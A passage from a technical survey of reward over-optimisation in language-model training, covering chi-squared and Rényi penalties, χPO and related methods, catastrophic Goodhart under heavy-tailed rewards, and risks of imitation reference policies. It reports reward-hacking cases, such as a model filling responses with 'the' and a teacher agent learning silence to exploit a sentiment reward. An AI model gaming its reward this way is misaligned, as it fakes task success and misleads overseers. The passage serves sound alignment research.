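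| $\lambda$ | Probabilities | Learned reward | True reward | True reward under KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588, 0.389, 0.023 | 0.459 | 0.342 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.476, 0.487, 0.037 | 0.598 | 0.414 | 0.310 |
| 0.16 | 0, 0.906, 0.094 | 1.188 | 0.719 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.773, 0.227 | 1.453 | 0.320 | −0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

At every learned reward short of the maximum, the chi-squared policy earns more true reward, and its best result is 0.719.

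The strength of the penalty still matters. At $\lambda=0.01$ the policy always gives the misjudged response and earns −2, because the learned reward rises by 2.68 over the reference while the penalty is only $99\lambda$, or 0.99. The policy does worse than the reference when $\lambda$ is below about 0.046. This still leaves more room for error than a KL penalty, since $\lambda$ can be a factor of 3.5 below its best value before the policy does worse than the reference, compared with a factor of 1.7 for $\beta$.

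### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

The bound on the reward error leads to a guarantee in a few lines. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\lambda\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $\pi$ be any policy we would like to match. Replacing $r$ by $\hat r$ changes the average reward of $\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ and that of $\hat\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi$ on the penalised objective,

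$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}+\lambda C^\pi+\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\lambda C^{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the danger from over-optimisation. It rises at first as $\hat\pi$ moves away from the reference, but the second term grows faster than the first, so the bracket can never exceed $\varepsilon^2/4\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C^\pi})$ then gives

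$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;2\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of the trained policy, only on that of the policy we want to match. The same step fails with a KL penalty because $\beta$ times the KL divergence can be far smaller than $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, as in the example with 0.9 nats.

In the three-response example, matching the policy that always gives the second response requires $\lambda=0.135$. The resulting policy earns 0.685, close to the best possible under this penalty, although the guarantee only ensures at least −0.86. Computing $\lambda$ this way also requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which depends on the true reward.

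### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), that needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) represents the reward as $\beta\ln z$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z+\ln z)$$

in its place and otherwise keeps the DPO loss, apart from clipping the difference between the two responses. The new term comes from the penalty $\beta\big(\tfrac12\chi^2+\mathrm{KL}\big)$, by the same inversion as in DPO. The KL part has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can give a response exactly zero probability, as in the table, and its reward can't then be worked out from the policy. Any positive weight on the KL part leads to the same guarantee.

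The change matters for responses that the policy has made much more likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose learned reward is one point above that of a response with $z=1$ must reach a ratio of about 22,000 under DPO but only 8.8 under χPO.

Their main theorem says that, with high probability, χPO falls short of any chosen policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

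Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $V$ limits the differences in implicit reward. The shortfall is in true reward, without any penalty subtracted. Several conditions apply:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Both responses in each comparison come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
- The network can represent the exact optimum for the mixed penalty.
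- For every policy the network can represent, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $V$.

The theorem also requires a $\beta$ matched to $C^\pi$, which the developer does not know. A $\beta$ chosen without it replaces $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ by $C^\pi$.

The bound is more useful for its dependence on coverage than for its size. If rewards range over three points, $e^{2R}$ is about 400, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor. Huang and colleagues regard the factor as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model, because choices between very unequal responses are nearly always the same and so reveal little about the size of the gap. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then achieve a guarantee that depends on single-policy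 coverage alone.

### Results on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each summary against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with the standard error over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
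| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO perform about equally well with the usual settings of one training pass and $\beta=0.05$. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, and at $\beta=0.005$ DPO collapses while χPO still wins about half its comparisons. These results support the claim that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, which is very useful when nobody can observe the true reward. They do not show that χPO produces a better model than well-tuned DPO.

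The comparison at equal $\beta$ also favours χPO somewhat, because χPO adds a further term to the KL penalty and so penalises more strongly at the same $\beta$. Its policies stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence. A comparison at equal divergence, like the one above for three responses, would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. χPO still lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at $\beta=0.05$, so it slows over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

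### Responses that no comparison includes

Song and colleagues identify a weakness of DPO that does not depend on the size of $\beta$. If no comparison in the dataset includes the third response, the DPO loss depends only on the odds between the first two, so a policy that gives the third response 99% of the time can have the lowest possible loss. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the reference covers every policy. Training against a reward model with a KL penalty computed on fresh samples requires less coverage, because the penalty keeps the policy within some distance of the reference, and the reference needs to cover only the policies within that distance.

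Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels, so the penalty requires only extra computation. On Reddit summaries, HyPO scored higher than DPO when judged by GPT-4 and had a lower KL divergence from the reference policy.

χPO also trains on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't escape this problem automatically. Its guarantee excludes the 99% policy by the limit $V$, which has to hold for all responses, including those absent from the data. The clipping in the loss acts only on pairs that the data contain.

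Another difficulty is that the comparisons often come from a policy other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the UltraFeedback dataset, a pool of models that includes GPT-4 wrote the responses, and a developer training a small model can't look up GPT-4's probabilities. The distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is then a poor guide to where the reward is uncertain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, instead estimate the uncertainty from disagreement between policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains a DPO-like policy on each, and scores every response by the lowest implicit reward it gets from these policies. If three policies give a response implicit rewards of 3, −1 and −2, PEPO uses −2.

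PEPO has a single-policy guarantee for problems with finitely many prompts and responses, and it improved on DPO for several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Generating a response takes more attempts when the policies disagree, because the method samples from one policy and rejects responses to which the others assign low probability. Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between the parts of the data. If labellers overrate long answers in every part, all the policies will learn the same bias.

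### Penalising only unsupported responses

A KL or chi-squared penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including changes among responses that the reward model scores accurately. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalise only tokens that the reward model's training data do not support. They train a network to predict both the reward and the next token in those data. Their Bellman operator replaces the action value with the lowest possible value where the predicted probability is zero, and applies the ordinary Bellman equation elsewhere. The operator is still a contraction, and for a policy that uses only supported tokens, the penalty leaves the values of those tokens unchanged.

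To test whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy, they collected responses generated during training and compared the reward model's choices with those of a stronger model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Random guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues tested the method, BSPO, against their regret-minimising approach, along with other methods.

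However, support is all-or-nothing. If the third response in our example counts as unsupported, the policy can give the second response every time and earn the maximum of 1, but if it counts as supported, nothing stops the policy from choosing it and earning −2. A sample of 100 responses from the reference has a 37% chance of missing the third response, so the outcome could depend on chance. A network's predicted probabilities are also never exactly zero, so an implementation needs a threshold, which has much the same role as $\beta$ or $\lambda$. The accuracy figures also suggest that the policy could still exploit errors among supported responses, since the reward model is wrong on a quarter of supported pairs.

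### Fast learning rates and what they measure

Other theoretical work seems to conflict with this, since it finds that a KL penalty makes learning much faster. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) study an agent that chooses responses and observes noisy rewards for $T$ rounds. Its regret is the total amount by which its policies fall short of the optimum. Earlier analyses gave regret that grows like $\sqrt T$, while theirs gives regret that grows like $(\ln T)/\beta$. Multiplying $T$ by 100 makes $\sqrt T$ ten times larger but adds only 4.6 to $\ln T$.

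For $K$ actions and no other structure, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves an upper bound on regret of order $K(\ln T)^2/\beta$ and a lower bound of order $K(\ln T)/\beta$. These results need no coverage condition, because the agent collects its own data and deliberately tries actions whose rewards are uncertain.

The shortfall shrinks quickly because of the shape of the regularised objective. As an earlier section showed, small errors in the estimated values cause a shortfall proportional to their square divided by $\beta$. The errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, so the shortfall shrinks like $1/n$.

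With a fixed dataset, coverage comes back in. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, subtract a margin of error from each response's average reward and then apply the exponential tilt. Let $M$ be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall is

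$$\min\Big\{\frac{M}{\beta n},\;\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\Big\},$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With $M=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, the two expressions meet at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$ the shortfall is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for any $\beta$ below the meeting point.

Single-policy coverage is sufficient here because of the margin of error. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does not use this margin, but its bound has an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains fast rates for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but the slow rate also returns there when the penalty is weak.

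The bounds Liu proved in November 2026 for problems with many steps have the same switch between a fast and a slow rate, which occurs where the shortfall equals $\beta$. Liu takes the rewards as known and estimates only the transitions, so the result does not cover errors in a learned reward. The other papers estimate rewards from noisy observations of the true reward that are right on average. More data removes that kind of error, but it would not remove a systematic bias in what labellers prefer.

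All these results measure the shortfall on the regularised objective, which is an easier target than true reward, and a strong penalty makes it easier still. For a single response with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy falls short of the regularised optimum by at most $1/(8\beta)$. At $\beta=10$, an agent can therefore come within 0.0125 of that optimum without any data or training, by using the reference policy. Liu proves a similar bound for many steps.

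In the three-response example with the correct rewards and $\beta=1$, the regularised optimum earns a true reward of 0.527, while always giving the second response earns 1. The fast rate describes how quickly an agent approaches 0.527. To get close to 1, the agent has to weaken the penalty, which in the worst case brings back the slower $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

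## Heavy-tailed reward errors and unreliable reference policies

A KL penalty protects against a wrong reward only if very large errors are rare enough under the reference policy and the reference policy is safe to stay near. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this protection can fail completely when the learned reward has a heavy tail. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying near a policy trained to imitate people is less safe than staying near the people's own behaviour.

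### Heavy and light tails

Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a learned reward above $x$. The reward is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0.$$

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal, Student's t and Pareto distributions have heavy ones. For a Pareto distribution with $\bar F(x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, a score above 20 has a probability of 1 in 8,000 and a score above 40 a probability of 1 in 64,000. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same probabilities are about $2\times10^{-9}$ and $4\times10^{-18}$.

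### High learned reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues build a policy that exploits a heavy tail. Pick a score $t$ and a constant $c$ below $t$. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities, and scale down every other response. The high-scoring responses now contribute at least $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the expected learned reward. For large $t$, the divergence from the reference is at most

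$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

Under a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. The table shows this for $c=10$.

| $t$ | Probability of a score above $t$ | KL, Pareto | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

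In the Pareto case, the expected learned reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5 while the divergence goes to zero. In the exponential case, a gain of 10 always requires a divergence of nearly 10 nats. A larger $c$ gives a larger gain, and under the Pareto tail the divergence still goes to zero. The result also applies to language models because token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over whole responses.

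The true reward $r$ hardly changes. If $r$ has a light tail under the reference policy, a policy with a small enough divergence from the reference cannot earn much more of it. For a normally distributed $r$ with standard deviation 1, the largest possible gain is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 0.024 for the last row. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation barely improves the true reward, not that it does damage.

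Optimisation can also lower the true reward if the responses with extreme learned rewards are extremely harmful. The true reward then has a heavy lower tail, and the same construction can lower it by as much as it raises $\hat r$. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a setting in which over-optimisation harms the true goal without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same finite variance at every value of the goal.

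### Why no optimal policy exists

The exponential tilting formula divides by $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]$. When $\hat r$ has a heavy tail under the reference policy, $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ grows faster than the probability of high scores shrinks, so this expectation is infinite and the formula defines no policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same work, points out that the regularised objective has no maximum either. Increasing $\beta$ does not help, because for any $\beta$ a large enough $t$ makes the penalty negligible. The policy in the last row of the table, for example, gains 15 points for a penalty of $0.0003\,\beta$.

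The expectation $\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta}]$ can also be infinite when $X$ has a light tail. If $X$ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the expectation is finite only when $\beta$ is above 1, whereas if $X$ is normally distributed, it is finite for every positive $\beta$.

The worst-case guarantee for a KL penalty (two sections back) fails in the same way, because its error term, $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}]$, is infinite when the reward error is heavy-tailed.

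A penalty of $\lambda\chi^2$ bounds the net gain even for some heavy-tailed $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ has a finite standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound used earlier gives a limit of $\sigma^2/(4\lambda)$. The Pareto policy with $t=1{,}000$ has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL divergence at order 1 and $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. They prove that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the gain in learned reward when the reward's tails fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$, for any $\theta > 0$. The theorem does not cover power laws such as the Pareto distribution.

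The theorem needs a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence, and a penalty on the divergence cannot replace it. Conditioning the reference policy on scores above $t$ gives a policy whose Rényi divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ at every order. Its expected learned reward is at least $t$, which grows faster than the divergence, so the penalised objective still has no maximum.

### Light tails and independent errors

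Kwa and colleagues also prove that true reward rises as $\beta$ falls if the error $\Delta=\hat r-r$ is independent of the true reward $r$ under the reference policy and both have light tails. The tilting factor splits into $e^{r/\beta}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and because of independence, the optimal policy has the same distribution of true reward as it would without error. True reward rises without limit if $r$ has no upper bound. The theorem also requires the expectation of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ to stay finite as $\beta$ shrinks.

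If $r$ and $\Delta$ are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the optimum at $\beta=1$ gains 5 points of learned reward and 1 point of true reward. The policy moves 2.5 nats from the reference to get this true gain, which would take only 0.5 nats with a perfect reward. However, further optimisation never lowers the true reward.

The same pattern appears when Kwa and colleagues model optimisation without KL divergence, as selecting responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $r$, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward of the selected responses to the average for all responses, because nearly every response that passes does so through a huge error. In simulations that kept the highest-scoring of $N$ draws, true reward rose steadily with $N$ when the error was normally distributed.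 With lognormal or Student's t errors, true reward peaked in five of six cases at an $N$ of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

The positive result can fail when the error is not independent of the true reward. In the three-response example, rewards are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, but over-optimisation still occurs because the whole error falls on the worst response. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which $r$ is standard normal and the learned reward is noisy only for mediocre responses, those with $r$ between −1 and 1. The noise has mean zero at every value of $r$. Yet as $\beta$ falls, the KL-regularised optimum concentrates on mediocre responses whose scores are inflated by noise, and its true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

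*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and models optimisation as selection above a threshold. If $r$ and $\Delta$ are jointly normal and $r$ has the larger variance, true reward keeps rising whatever the correlation between them. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the true reward is small, and selection drives the true reward to its minimum. The true reward reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the harm.

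Data on real reward models suggest that errors depend on answer quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

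That combination is enough to cause over-optimisation even when scores are normally distributed. Suppose half the reference policy's answers are correct, correct answers score one point higher on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The KL-regularised optimal policy is then correct 60% of the time at $\beta=1.25$, 50% at $\beta=0.625$ and about 0.2% at $\beta=0.25$.

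### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also computed the Hill estimator, which averages the log ratios of the largest scores to a cut-off and should stabilise if the tail follows a power law.

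Pythia's scores on random tokens looked normally distributed. So did Starling's scores on Llama's text, for which the Hill estimator did not stabilise. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and a Hill estimate that stayed near 0.20, which would correspond to $\bar F(x)$ falling like $x^{-5}$. The result on Llama's text is more relevant because no developer uses random tokens as a reference policy.

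Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the experiments also used an optimisation method designed for attacks on language models to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score is only about 0.02 points higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead give only responses that rank in the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own. For the gain to offset the KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, the sequence would have to score about 134 points above average.

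This is good evidence that a KL penalty handles this kind of gibberish, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A light-tailed $\hat r$ also suggests that the error is light-tailed, but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in $r$ and $\Delta$ could in principle cancel.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses toxicity scores to show how easily measurements of tail heaviness can mislead. Adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 also gave false signs of a heavy tail, which disappeared after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. Zhou notes that this second problem does not affect the results of Kwa and colleagues, because they used unbounded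 scores, but that they did not check whether their estimates were stable across cut-offs in a fitted tail model.

By Zhou's formula, the top 1% of 16,000 responses determines a tail index near zero only to within about 0.16. Even an index of exactly zero would not establish that a KL optimum exists, because the lognormal distribution, like the normal, has a tail index of zero, but its tail is heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

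In most later measurements, ordinary responses have light-tailed scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports an upper tail close to a truncated normal distribution in samples of 5,000 Skywork-Reward-V2 scores for partial solutions to a competition problem. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how scores cluster near the maximum, which is a different property from the one in the theorem.

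The tail also depends on which model writes the responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses 13 learned reward models to select from increasing numbers of samples. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on a set of programming problems, performance at 32 samples was 1 point below its peak for responses from Llama 3 8B and 18 points below for responses from Claude 3 Haiku. The top-scoring wrong answers looked polished rather than malformed, so they are probably far more likely under the reference policy than the sequence Kwa and colleagues found, and a KL penalty would suppress them less.

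### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem guarantees that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will reach them. In the last row of the table, the exploited responses have a probability of $10^{-18}$ under the reference, so a training run that starts from the reference would almost certainly never sample one by chance. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the learned reward and the divergence would more likely both grow large, and the theorem does not determine the true reward in that case.

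A commenter on the earlier post objected that responses with enormous rewards would have to appear during training to influence the policy, and that developers could easily spot them as outliers. The post's reply accepts the criticism, and the post now calls detection "difficult" instead of "impossible". The remaining worry is that future training methods may be better at optimisation and harder to inspect. The objection seems right for current methods, as long as someone looks at the largest rewards.

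Training finds the exploit when it is easy to reach. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted $\beta$ to aim for a divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more often, then later filled its responses with the word while the learned reward passed $10^9$. They caution that the outcome depends on the training settings.

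In a less artificial pipeline, Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw a similar contrast when the policy directly exploited weaknesses in a reward model. All runs used $\beta=1$, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence at these orders, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

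The theorem does not strictly apply to a reward with an upper limit. When a model writes texts of limited length, its reward always has such a limit, because there are only finitely many possible responses. If rewards span a range $R$, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 from the reference policy can raise its expected reward by at most about $0.012R$. For a range of 10 points, that is a negligible 0.12 points. For a range of a million, it is 12,000 points, which is too large for the bound to offer any protection, and Kwa and colleagues treat such a reward as heavy-tailed in effect.

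Clipping the learned reward is therefore an easy precaution when extreme scores are likely to be errors, but it works poorly when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. If its reward were clipped, the agent would ignore the largest gains and losses.

### When the reference is an imitation

Even with moderate rewards, a KL penalty fails if the reference policy gives too much probability to behaviour that nobody wants. A language model used as the reference predicts what people would write. Let $\tau$ be the policy of the people it imitates. Training on their text makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ small. Safety requires $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ to be small, but this does not follow from the other two being small.

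Suppose people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, with $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.01$. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator's policy, but an infinite divergence from the people's.

More data would normally reduce the 1%, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the reduction is too small in new situations. They prove this for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrators' behaviour. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, and the imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predict the data.

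Any program that predicts well can be extended with an instruction to obtain nearly the maximum reward once event $E$ happens. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If the instruction takes $m$ bits, the extended program keeps at least $2^{-m}$ of the original's weight. A policy that behaves like the imitator until $E$ and then seeks reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $m$ bits, or $0.69\,m$ nats, over its whole lifetime. With $m=20$, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the bound is 13.9 nats however long the policy acts afterwards.

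The instruction has to specify the event, the reward function, the search method and a target value. Its length does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved. As the dataset grows, more of the simplest events will already have occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe budget therefore barely rises with more data.

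How worrying this is depends on $m$, which nobody has measured for a neural network. If the instruction took 1,000 bits, a total limit of a few dozen nats would rule out the switch. But 1,000 bits is about 693 nats, and a penalty that tolerates 0.01 nats per token allows that much after about 69,000 tokens, so an agent that runs for a long time could still switch. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, though Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, which real systems may approach as they improve.

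They do not blame KL divergence in particular. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, would be worse, because it lets the policy move probability straight to reward-maximising actions that even a perfect reference never takes. A chi-squared penalty for the one-in-a-million switch would be about a million instead of 13.9, but over long sequences it also penalises harmless changes severely. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens compounds to about 21,000.

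### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral, which played the student and also served as the reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a separate sentiment model, from 0 to 1. The usual fixed penalty was hard to tune, so they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

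With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with nothing, which the sentiment model scored as a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL divergence. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between messages to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy only part of the time.

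GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often and the 20-nat agent sent them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is small.

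A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always show a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, and infer that the agent is further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and blank templates and broken transcripts in web text might make silence more common than it seems. The experiment does show that a predictive model readily continues a simple pattern once the pattern has begun. As they acknowledge, it does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because the simplicity of silence does not come from its being optimal.

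### A reference that asks for help

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen had developed with other colleagues in 2022. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give an ordinary action probabilities of 0.98, 0.999 and 1, and a strange one 0.02, 0.001 and 0. The imitator takes the ordinary action with probability 0.98, never takes the strange one, and stops to ask a person what to do the remaining 2% of the time.

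If the true demonstrator is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second and rules out any action the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

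The agent needs a person available to help, though its requests become rare, because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent can surpass it. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of separately trained models, like the one in PEPO, might approximate the set. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this when a failure could be catastrophic, unless developers have strong reasons to believe the ensemble includes every plausible model of the demonstrator.

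## What experiments show about the penalty and over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward of the policy at many points during training, and paying people to judge enough responses is expensive. Most experiments therefore replace people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and the policy trains against the smaller model. The gold model's score then serves as the true reward.

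### Rise and fall with the square root of KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised each learned reward with PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Under both methods the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

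Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and let $R$ be its gain in true reward. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where each method has its own $a$ and $b$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at the reference's level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and takes 7.4 times the peak's divergence to lose the whole gain. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the reference.

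The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, predicted new scores well when tested up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

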